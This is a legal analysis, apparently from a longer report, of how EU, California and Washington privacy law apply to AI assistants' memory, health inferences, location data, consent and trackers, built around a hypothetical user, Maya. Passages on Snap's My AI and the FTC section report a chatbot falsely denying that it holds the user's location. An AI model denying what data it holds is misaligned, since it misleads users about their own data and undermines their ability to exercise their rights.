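Because Maya lives in Dublin, she has a legal right to ask what a company's logs and backups contain about her, though she can't inspect them herself. The GDPR gives her this and other rights over her personal data, whatever controls the company offers in its settings. Courts have rarely ruled on AI assistants, so most of the guidance on how these rights apply comes from cases about exam scripts, pharmacies and social media. Lawyers disagree about how far those cases apply to AI assistants.

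### Is an inference personal data?

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU Court of Justice at first took a fairly narrow view of when conclusions about people count as personal data. In YS (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the document in which an official had assessed their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not, partly because the applicants couldn't check the analysis for accuracy as they could a date of birth.

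The Court took a broader view in Nowak (2017). An Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court decided that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because an opinion counts if its content, purpose or effect links it to a particular person. In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency (C-487/21), the Court added that personal data include information a company produces by processing other data, such as an assessment of someone's ability to pay.

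A note that Maya is probably pregnant is much closer to the examiner's comments than to the legal analysis in YS. It would be personal data even if it were wrong. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, which would be useless if errors didn't count as personal data.

It's less clear whether a conclusion is personal data when the model draws it while writing a reply and the software never stores it. The conclusion affects what Maya reads, which favours treating it as personal data, but a company could argue that a passing calculation isn't a separate piece of information. The raw fish warning is in her chat history and is personal data either way.

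EDPS v SRB (2025) concerned an EU banking authority that collected comments from people affected by a bank's failure, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that people's opinions relate to them, but that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A similar argument could apply to Duck.ai, which removes the user's IP address before passing a message to another company's model. The argument fails if the message itself identifies its author, as chats often do.

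### Who is the controller?

A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data only on the controller's behalf. Snap built My AI on OpenAI's models and chose to offer the chatbot and let it use locations from Snapchat, which suggests that Snap is a controller. OpenAI's role would depend on whether it used the messages for its own purposes.

| What the model provider does | App company | Model provider |
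|---|---|---|
| Only generates replies for the app | Controller | Processor |
| Also trains its own models on the messages | Controller for the replies | Controller for the training |
| Runs a memory feature that selects facts about the app's users | Controller | Disputed: processor or joint controller |

The third arrangement is difficult because European regulators let a processor choose technical details but not the "essential means", such as which data to keep and for how long. A memory system determines both in every conversation. The provider could argue that the app company decided to turn the feature on.

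Responsibility can also differ from one stage to the next. In Fashion ID (2019), the Court held that a clothing website with Facebook's "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. An assessor should therefore ask who decides at each stage, from collecting Maya's location to showing it in a reply. If two companies are joint controllers, she can make her requests to either.

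### Legal basis and purpose

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Three are relevant to a consumer assistant: the user's consent, the need to perform a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interests.

In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), a case about Facebook, the Court held that a company can rely on its contract with a user to justify processing only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service in the contract. It doubted that personalised content met this test, since Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it. An assistant needs a location to find a restaurant "near me", but it doesn't need Maya's question from March.

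To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the user's rights and interests don't outweigh it. Users' reasonable expectations count in this last step. In the American survey of ChatGPT users, people were much more willing to share their chat history than their email to get personalised answers. The case for legitimate interests is therefore likely to be stronger for memory of earlier chats than for a connected mailbox.

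| Data in Maya's restaurant request | Most plausible basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| City | Contract | Doesn't justify keeping the city afterwards |
| Local hour | Contract, for opening times | Doesn't cover guesses about her sleep |
| "Just pick one" instruction | Contract or legitimate interests | Few, since she wrote it for this purpose |
| Folic acid note | Consent | She must have agreed to this kind of use |
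| Possible pregnancy | Consent | She may not have known about it |

A new use must also be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data. Article 6(4) lists factors to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the setting of the original collection, the sensitivity of the data and the likely consequences. The test resembles contextual integrity, and several factors weigh against the new use in Maya's case. Advice about a vitamin has little to do with choosing a restaurant, the data are sensitive, and she had no reason to expect the warning.

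The company would probably answer that its purpose in March was already "personalised assistance", so the use in May wasn't new. European regulators warned against such broad descriptions in 2013, giving "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. Lawyers still disagree about how precisely a company must describe the purposes of a general assistant, which people use for almost anything.

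In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over location data it had processed between May 2018 and February 2020, according to The Next Web's *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data* (2026). The regulator found that Google had breached the rules on lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accountability and how long data can be kept. Its deputy commissioner said people could have been unaware that Google was using their location to infer their interests. Google replied that the case concerned old policies, since changed. The decision isn't about Gemini, but using location both to give local answers and to make guesses about users raises the same questions for an assistant.

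### When an inference counts as health data

Article 9 bars companies from processing special category data, such as data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The Court has interpreted these categories broadly in three cases:

- In OT (2022, C-184/20), Lithuanian law required some officials to publish declarations of interests online. The name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that data count as special category data if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them.
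- In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), the Court applied Article 9 to visits to websites and apps that reveal sensitive facts. It made no difference whether the information was correct or whether Facebook had wanted to learn it.
- In Lindenapotheke (2024, C-21/23), a German pharmacy sold medicines through Amazon that only pharmacies may sell. The Court treated customers' order details as health data even for medicines that needed no prescription, and even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

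Together, these rulings make it hard to escape Article 9 by pointing out that a guess was uncertain or wrong.

| The truth about Maya | Is the inference health data? |
|---|---|
| She is pregnant | Almost certainly |
| She is hoping to become pregnant | Very probably, since it still concerns her health and medical plans |
| She isn't pregnant and never planned to be | Probably, because correctness made no difference in the Meta case |
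| She asked for her sister | Probably for Maya, by analogy with the pharmacy's customers, and also for her sister if the chat identifies her |

Lawyers disagree mainly about when Article 9 starts to apply. On the broad reading, Maya's question was health data as soon as she typed it in March, because someone could deduce a possible pregnancy from it. Other lawyers would apply Article 9 only when a company draws that conclusion or intends to. They argue that the broad reading would cover almost everything, since even a message sent at 3 a.m. can suggest insomnia. Lindenapotheke required only some probability and set no minimum, so it doesn't settle how weak a clue can be. The dispute matters less for Maya's reply in May, because the model appears to have drawn the conclusion.

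The Meta ruling also creates a problem for background summaries. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9 applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A year of someone's chats will almost certainly contain at least one sensitive item, so Article 9 would cover all the chats used for a summary unless the company can separate out the sensitive data.

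Some lawyers want the more lenient approach the Court took to search engines in GC v CNIL (2019). A search engine can't check every web page in advance, so the Court applied Article 9 mainly when a person asked for a link to be removed. That comparison may help companies that train models on billions of web pages, but it helps much less with memory, because the service itself writes the note about Maya.

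Explicit consent is the only exception that fits an ordinary chatbot well. Maya hadn't made her question public, and the exception for medical care requires a professional who is bound by secrecy. Strictly, a company may need explicit consent even to answer a health question. It could argue that someone who types such a question after a clear notice has consented to its use for the answer. Whether typing is explicit enough is disputed, but even if it is, Maya's consent would cover the answer in March and not the restaurant in May.

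### Consent and the memory switch

Consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information, and through a clear action. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Explicit consent also requires an express statement, such as ticking an empty box beside a sentence that describes how the data will be used.

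A memory feature that is on by default doesn't meet this standard, because a user who never opens the settings has done nothing to consent. In Planet49 (2019), the Court ruled that a box the company had already ticked couldn't show consent to cookies. A provider with memory on by default therefore needs another legal basis for processing ordinary data, and it has no consent for health data unless it asks separately.

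Turning on a general switch is a clear action, but the switch may cover too much. In the nearest comparison, France's regulator fined Google €50 million over how it informed Android users and asked them to accept personalised advertising. The country's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020 (Hunton, *French Highest Administrative Court Upholds 50 Million Euro Fine Against Google*, 2020). The case concerned advertising rather than memory, but it shows that a choice somewhere in an account's settings doesn't prove valid consent.

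Can such a switch cover inferences the model hasn't drawn yet? One view is that it can't, because nobody can make an informed choice about an unknown conclusion. The opposing view is that people often agree to a category without knowing each item in it, as patients do when they let a doctor run blood tests. The second view is more convincing if the company describes the category and its uses. "Remember things about me" describes neither. A request like this would have a better chance:

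```
Remember health topics from my chats, including things the assistant
works out that I haven't said. Use them for questions about food,
exercise and medicine.
[ ] Yes, I agree      You can change this at any time in Memory.
```

With this consent, a service could probably defend the warning about raw fish, but not a mention of Maya's possible pregnancy in a letter to her landlord. Claude's sensitive-topic setting is closer to this model than a general memory switch is, because it is separate and off by default. A company that relies on such a setting for consent should still tell users that it covers inferences as well as facts they state.

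Asking for consent later doesn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant that asks "Shall I remember that you're pregnant?" has already drawn the conclusion it needed consent to draw. It could instead ask whether to remember Maya's question about vitamins, since she knows she asked it.

### Telling Maya, and answering her request

A company must tell people what it does with their data, and the deadline depends on where the data came from. When a company collects data from the person concerned, Article 13 requires it to tell them at that time. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. In Másdi (2024), a case about Hungarian Covid certificates, the Court treated data that a controller generates itself as covered by Article 14.

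By that reasoning, Article 14 covers the inference about Maya. The company must tell her within a month what kinds of data it has, where they came from and why it uses them. If it uses the data to communicate with her, it must tell her by the first such message. A strict lawyer could argue that the deadline was the restaurant reply. The company could answer that its privacy notice had already told her everything required, but that defence works only if the notice mentions inferences about health.

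Companies must also name the recipients of the data, or at least describe them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, connects reports that OpenAI pays people to read chats with EDPS v SRB, a 2025 ruling that puts the duty to inform on the company that collects the data. The Court judged this duty from the collecting body's point of view, so it didn't matter that Deloitte, which received the comments in that case, couldn't identify the people who wrote them.

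Under Article 15, Maya can ask any controller for a copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to reply. It can take two more months if the request is complex. The regulators' guidance on access covers inferred data as well as data the user supplied. Her request should name what she wants:

- saved memories, memory summaries and any categories or scores attached to her account
- conclusions about her health, with the conversations they came from
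- the location data it holds and how it obtained them
- the companies that received any of this

The company can leave out material that would harm other people's rights, and it can't provide a copy of an inference it never stored. It may also cite the YS judgment to withhold internal analysis, though the Nowak judgment makes that difficult when the analysis assesses the user. The separate right to move data to another service is narrower because it covers only data the user provided, not inferences.

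Enforcing the right of access can take years. On 13 November 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine against MTCH, the company behind Tinder, after an inquiry into how it handled users' requests for their data. The commission had opened the inquiry in January 2020.

### Correcting and erasing an inference

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. Loomba and Leong give the example of someone with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much may record that the user no longer has the allergy, and later recommendations would then rely on that mistake.

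It's less clear when a guess counts as inaccurate. "Maya may be pregnant" could be an accurate record of what the system estimated in May even if she wasn't pregnant. But once she corrects it, the company has no good reason to keep using it in replies. A note that includes its source and date and is marked as a guess is easier to correct than the bare statement "Maya is pregnant". The date matters because a correct guess can later become false.

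The privacy group noyb has complained twice about inaccurate statements by ChatGPT. Its 2024 complaint in Austria concerned a public figure's wrong date of birth, which noyb said OpenAI could not correct. Its 2025 complaint in Norway concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who ChatGPT falsely said had murdered two of his children. A model produces such statements from its training, so there is no single record to edit. Loomba and Leong point out that saved memory usually sits in storage the company can search, much like a customer database. A company therefore has much less excuse for failing to correct a memory.

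Maya can ask for erasure under Article 17 if she withdraws her consent or the company no longer needs the data. If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can object under Article 21, and it must stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the company erases her question, it should normally erase the conclusion drawn from it too, since the conclusion is also her personal data and rests on the same consent. The company can keep some data despite her request, such as data it needs for legal claims.

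### Defaults and data from the device

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a product and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose requires. An assessor can therefore ask, for every field in the context window, whether the answer would be worse without it. The user's local time passes this test when the user asks for a restaurant late at night, but not when they ask to have a spelling mistake corrected.

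The older ePrivacy Directive separately requires a company to get consent before it stores or reads information on a user's phone or computer, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

Reading a phone's coordinates falls under this rule. If Maya asks for the nearest pharmacy and turns on location sharing, the company has a strong argument that it needs the coordinates to answer her. The exception wouldn't cover keeping them to build a record of her movements. A script that reads her browser's time zone for advertising would also need consent.

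Internet addresses are more disputed. Devices send them automatically, so a company can argue that it received Maya's address without reading anything from her device. The regulators took a broader view in their 2024 guidance, which covers some uses of addresses for tracking. Either way, the GDPR still applies to a city that the company estimates from the address and links to Maya's account.

### People who never agreed

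The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it probably doesn't apply to a friend of Maya's who lets an AI agent read messages about Maya's pregnancy. It still applies to the company that runs the agent.

That company has no consent from Maya, and her friend can't give it for her. Article 14 in principle requires the company to inform her. If contacting everyone in a mailbox would take disproportionate effort, it can use other measures, such as a public notice. Maya could send the company an access request without an account, though it might have trouble finding notes that refer to her only by first name.

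On a strict reading, no exception in Article 9 would let the company store a note about her pregnancy. A company would answer that email services have always held messages about other people's illnesses. But an agent with memory may do more than keep the message, by picking out the pregnancy and recording it as a fact about an identifiable person. The comparison with email is therefore weaker for such an agent than for one that only searches messages when asked.

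On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their tools took from private messages, but they promised not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR for both users and non-users.

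The statement doesn't name the companies. It concerns training, and doesn't settle whether an agent may read a friend's message to answer a question or keep a note about the friend afterwards. The regulator says it will continue to examine other issues with agents.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, sets out its main transparency duties in Article 50. A provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Companies that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell the people affected. Labelling rules also apply to deepfakes and some published text.

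None of this requires an assistant to tell Maya that it has her city, which memories it used or what it inferred about her. The duty to disclose emotion recognition has little effect, because the AI Act defines it as using biometric data such as a face or voice, which excludes a model that infers sadness from typed words. Article 50 leaves the GDPR's duties in place, so a label saying "You are chatting with an AI" satisfies only the AI Act.

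Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed giving companies until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Negotiators later reached a compromise on the AI rules, so the adopted text may give a different date. The marking duty concerns the assistant's output, not its users' data.

### The UK's My AI inquiry

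The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In October 2023 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot, My AI. The regulator suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks before launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had done a better assessment.

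Snap then revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO concluded that the new version met the legal requirements. It closed the case without a final notice or a fine, and warned other companies to assess such risks before releasing a product.

The case is therefore a precedent about assessing risks in advance. The ICO didn't rule on whether My AI broke the law when it denied having a user's location. A thorough assessment should still have found that fault, since it is simple to test what a chatbot says about the user's own data.

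### Italy's case against OpenAI

The best-known European case about a chatbot led to a large fine that was later overturned. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. It lifted the ban in April on conditions that included a public information campaign.

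In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not notified the regulator of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had told people too little about its use of their data, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out the earlier campaign.

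The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in a European Economic Area country answers mainly to that country's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main office in Europe.

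The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The court disagreed. Relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, it held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead regulator, whatever the kind of breach. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that otherwise a court would have to examine the alleged breach before deciding who had the power to investigate it.

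The ruling doesn't mean that OpenAI complied with the law. One commentator, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), had questioned the size of the fine but found the underlying breaches hard to dispute. ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the questions. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the judgment sets no deadline for Ireland to act, and that other regulators had already sent their files there.

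PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls the Italian penalty the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch. That depends on what counts as a launch, since the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. That decision also concerned legal basis, transparency and age checks. Neither case produced a ruling on memory or on inferences about a particular user.

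### Trackers in nine assistants

Data about a conversation can also reach other companies through trackers on the web page. Many sites contain these small programs, which come from advertising or analytics companies and record what visitors do. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, examined the web versions of nine assistants and the Android apps of eight of them.

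Every service contained at least one outside advertiser or tracker, and the researchers found 44 such organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent out material from conversations, including web addresses, titles, prompts and screenshots, often with a lasting identifier that could connect it to one user.

This can happen because trackers commonly collect a page's title and address. On a shopping site, these might reveal that someone looked at shoes. An assistant usually titles each chat based on the user's first message, so the same tracker might collect a title such as "Folic acid before pregnancy". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found trackers collecting conversational context on ChatGPT and Grok, and suggests that platforms use less specific titles.

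A chat's web address reveals little if only the chat's owner can open it. Oliveira and colleagues found that some providers let anyone with the address read the entire conversation, so a tracker that received the address could read the conversation too. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a larger survey, found that 15 of 20 chatbots shared chat addresses or identifiers with outside companies. These studies measured what trackers could receive, so they don't prove that an advertising company read Maya's chat or acted on it.

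Some trackers started only after users accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing those cookies reduces the exposure. Both the ePrivacy rule on devices and the GDPR apply. A title about folic acid may be health data, and accepting "analytics cookies" is unlikely to count as explicit consent to share it.

Oliveira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and to European regulators. National regulators can enforce the ePrivacy rule without waiting for Ireland's regulator. France did so in September 2025, fining Google €325 million for setting cookies without valid consent and for showing advertisements between emails, according to the EDPB's *French SA* (2025).

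### Guidance and pending changes in December 2026

Little of what regulators have published about AI would settle Maya's case. The EDPB's main opinion on AI models, from December 2024, explains when companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and use a model. It does not cover special category data, compatible purposes or data protection by design, the three subjects on which the restaurant reply is weakest.

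Ireland's guidance comes partly from private discussions with companies. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies consult the regulator before launching a product. Consultation can stop a harmful feature early, as it apparently did with training on private messages. But it produces promises and design changes instead of published rulings, so other companies and users learn less about what the law requires. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the regulator expects more cases about agents.

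The UK's ICO has published an initial assessment of agents. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the ICO's definition, which covers language models connected to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems. The definition helps decide which products to assess, but an initial assessment doesn't have the force of a ruling.

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. One part would make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI. Another would have narrowed the definition of personal data for organisations that can't identify the people concerned.

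On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. They would keep the present definition of personal data and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They also want simpler rules for AI training and cookies. Talks with the European Parliament and the Commission come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In mid-November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

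Campaigners and some lawyers disagree about whether the changes are needed. noyb's *AI* (2026) objects that a leaked draft would put AI companies' profits ahead of people's fundamental rights. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the removal of several proposals in March but still called for rejecting the package. On the other side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret any new exemptions just as narrowly.

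The existing GDPR applies to Maya's request until the EU adopts a final text and it takes effect. Some of her strongest arguments would hold even under the proposed AI provisions, because a company with a legitimate interest in running an assistant would still have to justify using her health data and respond if she objected.

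## Applying United States law

If Maya had asked the same questions in San Francisco or Seattle, her rights would depend mainly on state law, because the United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal laws cover particular kinds of organisation, such as hospitals, health insurers and banks. The main health privacy law usually doesn't apply to a consumer assistant answering a question about vitamins. California has one of the broadest state laws on personal data, and Washington has one of the strictest on health data.

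### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives California residents a right to know what personal information a business has about them. It applies to companies with annual revenue above a threshold, originally $25 million, and to some smaller ones that trade heavily in data. Its definition of personal information includes internet addresses, location, online activity, and inferences drawn from any of these "to create a profile about a consumer".

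A state legislator asked whether the CCPA's right to know covers inferences that a business has generated itself. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and his deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), answered that it covers an inference that meets two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information listed in the CCPA, and must use it to create a profile, which means predicting a notable characteristic of the person. A business that works out a full postal code to deliver a parcel, then deletes the code, doesn't have to disclose it.

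Bonta and Lee concluded that the right covers information collected *about* a consumer, not only *from* one. They were responding to the suggestion in the legislator's letter that a business doesn't "collect" something it works out internally. They also wrote that a company can keep its algorithm secret but normally has to disclose the conclusions it produced about the person asking. If the company withholds a conclusion as a trade secret, it must explain why and be able to prove the claim. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually give such opinions considerable weight.

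A background summary that describes Maya as probably pregnant would meet both conditions. It's less clear whether the same conclusion would meet them if the model reached it only while writing the restaurant reply. The company could argue that the conclusion, like the postal code, was used once and discarded. Maya could answer that it predicted something about her and was meant to affect what she ate. Her argument would be easier under European law, which doesn't require a profile.

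Maya's right to delete the conclusion is weaker than her right to see it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a deletion request as one to delete information the business collected *from* the consumer. A company could therefore use Bonta and Lee's distinction to delete Maya's question and keep its guess. She could have a wrong guess corrected, but that wouldn't help if she were pregnant. Bonta and Lee mention pregnancy as an example of a sensitive inference that can be especially painful when wrong or out of date.

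The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) amended the CCPA to specify that personal information can exist in various formats, including AI systems that can produce it. A company therefore can't avoid the law simply by arguing that the information is in a model rather than a database.

### Health inferences in Washington

The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) deals with inferences more directly. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including conclusions an algorithm draws from non-health information. It also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company collects health data when its model infers that Maya is pregnant, even if she never told the company.

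A company may collect such data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person requested. When Maya asked about folic acid in March, the assistant needed to collect her question to answer it. European law may require explicit consent even for that.

Keeping the question for later is harder to justify, because "collect" also includes "retain". The inference in May is harder still, since the assistant could have found her a restaurant without it. The company could argue that she had asked for a personalised service, but Washington law doesn't count agreement to general terms of use as consent. A request for consent must describe the data, the purpose and the specific ways the company will use the data. A memory feature that is on by default would probably fail this test, as it does in Europe.

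The law might even apply to Maya in Dublin. It protects people whose health data a company collects in Washington, wherever they live, and it defines "collect" to include processing in any manner. Read literally, this could cover a conversation that passes through a data centre in the state.

| | European Union | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored note that Maya is probably pregnant | Personal data and almost certainly health data | Personal information if it is part of a profile | Consumer health data |
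| Conclusion drawn only while writing a reply | Disputed | Disputed | Covered, because inferring counts as collecting |
| Using it to recommend a restaurant | Needs explicit consent | Needs consent if she wouldn't reasonably expect the use | Needs consent unless the use is necessary |
| Time to answer her request | One month, or three if complex | 45 days, or up to 90 | 45 days, or up to 90 |
| Deleting the conclusion | Usually required | Doubtful | Required, with up to six months for backups |
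| Suing the company herself | Possible | Only over certain data breaches | Possible if she shows harm to her business or property |

The rule in the last row limits Washington's law in practice. An embarrassing warning about raw fish may not have cost Maya any money, so she might have to rely on the state's attorney general to act.

### Sensitive information and the 1,850-foot circle

California gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, which includes precise geolocation. Under the Civil Code, location data count as precise if they come from a device and a business uses them, or intends to use them, to place someone within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres), or about one square kilometre. Washington uses a radius of 1,750 feet and treats precise location as health data only if it could reasonably suggest that someone was seeking health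 care.

| Location data | Approximate area | Precise in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone coordinates accurate to 10 metres | 300 square metres | Yes |
| Area that Google stores for a Gemini chat | More than 3 square kilometres | No |
| San Francisco, estimated from an internet address | 120 square kilometres | No |
| Home address that the user types | One building | Probably not, because it doesn't come from a device |
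| Reply listing the three nearest pharmacies | A few streets | Disputed |

The last row matters for ChatGPT because its replies stay in the chat history. The service derived the list of pharmacies from coordinates, and the list could still place the user within the circle even though it isn't a set of coordinates itself.

Data outside the sensitive category still have some protection. California's *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026) lists internet addresses among the lesser-known kinds of personal information that businesses collect in the background. So a user can ask for a city estimate linked to their account, even though it isn't precise.

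The sensitive category also covers the contents of emails and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient. Maya's chats are addressed to the assistant, so they don't become sensitive just because they are messages. Emails in a connected mailbox are covered, because she exchanged them with other people. In this respect the law treats an assistant's access to Gmail more strictly than its access to past chats, which matches what users in the American survey preferred.

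The category covers health information that a business has "collected and analyzed". A question about folic acid that is only stored in a chat history might not qualify, but it almost certainly does once a memory system has processed it and inferred something about Maya's health.

### The right to limit use

Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information. The business then has 15 business days to stop every use outside a list of permitted purposes. This is an opt-out, so a company may often use health data until someone objects, which the GDPR doesn't allow.

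One permitted purpose is providing what an average consumer would expect from the service. In the regulations' example, a navigation app may use a person's precise location to give directions, but a game that doesn't obviously need the location may not use it. By the same reasoning, an assistant may use coordinates to find the nearest pharmacy.

Another exception covers sensitive information that a business doesn't use to infer characteristics. The California Privacy Protection Agency's example is a website with a search box for articles about health conditions. The site may use a search to find articles, as long as it doesn't draw conclusions about the person searching. Maya's question in March closely resembles such a search. The exception would no longer apply if the service used her question to work out whether she was pregnant.

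The company might reply that its purpose in May was to find a restaurant and that the inference was incidental. This argument has some chance of succeeding in California, because the exception depends on the purpose of the processing. It would be weaker in Europe, where the Court of Justice held that Facebook's intention did not affect whether data were sensitive.

Even if Maya never asks for a limit, a separate rule lets a business use personal information only for purposes that people would reasonably expect, or for other disclosed purposes compatible with the context in which it collected the information. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Any other use requires consent. The California Privacy Protection Agency judges what people would expect partly by their relationship with the business, the type of data, and how clearly the business explained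 its plans. It warns that someone who provides information for one product may not expect the company to use it for another.

This comes close to contextual integrity, but it gives weight to disclosure, which helps companies. If a company prominently explained that memory carries health topics into other conversations, the restaurant reply would be easier to defend. The company would still have to show that using the folic acid question was proportionate to helping the user choose somewhere to eat.

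### Risk assessments and automated decisions

Since 1 January 2026, California has required businesses to assess the risks before they begin processing sensitive information. A business whose assistant reads a connected mailbox, uses precise location or analyses health questions will therefore generally need to do an assessment. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete it.

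The assessment must name a specific purpose, the minimum information needed for it, the likely harms and the planned safeguards. A purpose such as "to improve our services" is too vague. The agency's examples of psychological harm include distress when someone's purchase of pregnancy tests is disclosed, which is close to Maya's case. If a product changes in a way that makes harm more likely, the business must update its assessment within 45 days. Switching from saved notes to background summaries could be such a change.

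A business also needs an assessment if it uses automated processing to infer someone's health, interests or behaviour from their presence in a sensitive location, such as a pharmacy, clinic or place of worship. This would cover an assistant that inferred that a user was ill from their weekly visits to a clinic. Another rule covers certain inferences an employer makes by systematically observing its workers, and could apply to an assistant installed at work.

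Users won't normally see these assessments. Companies have to send the agency only summary information and a signed statement that they completed the assessments. The first submissions are due by 1 April 2028. The agency or the attorney general can require a company to provide a full report within 30 days.

California's rules on automated decisions will affect consumer assistants less. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and the rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. A restaurant recommendation isn't such a decision, and the definition expressly excludes advertising. But a landlord who let an assistant reject tenants without meaningful human review would have to notify applicants, explain how the system used their data, and usually offer an opt-out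 or an appeal to a person.

### When a false denial is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the country under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its test, from a 1983 policy statement, has three parts:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

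The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, which largely removes the objection that a chatbot can't lie because it has no intentions.

Suppose Maya asks an assistant whether it knows where she is, and it denies having her location although "Dublin" is in its context window. The answer is false, and most people have no way to check it. The answer is probably also material, because the FTC normally presumes that express claims are material and someone who believes this one may leave location sharing on or keep using the service.

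The company could argue in its defence that a model's output isn't the company's own claim, that it had warned users about mistakes, or that its help page was accurate. The first argument is the least settled. The other two are weaker, because Maya couldn't tell from a general warning which answer was wrong, and she asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to search the help pages. A denial that appears once in 10,000 tests would be easier to excuse than one that appears in 70 of every 100.

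The case is less clear if the assistant could get her location only through a tool it hadn't used, but a reasonable user would probably still understand the denial as a statement about the whole service.

In more conventional cases, the FTC compares a company's written promises with its conduct. For example, it settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match over allegations that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by sharing users' photos and locations with an unrelated company. In a case about a chatbot's denial, the FTC would also have to attribute the model's words to the company.

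### The American cases about My AI

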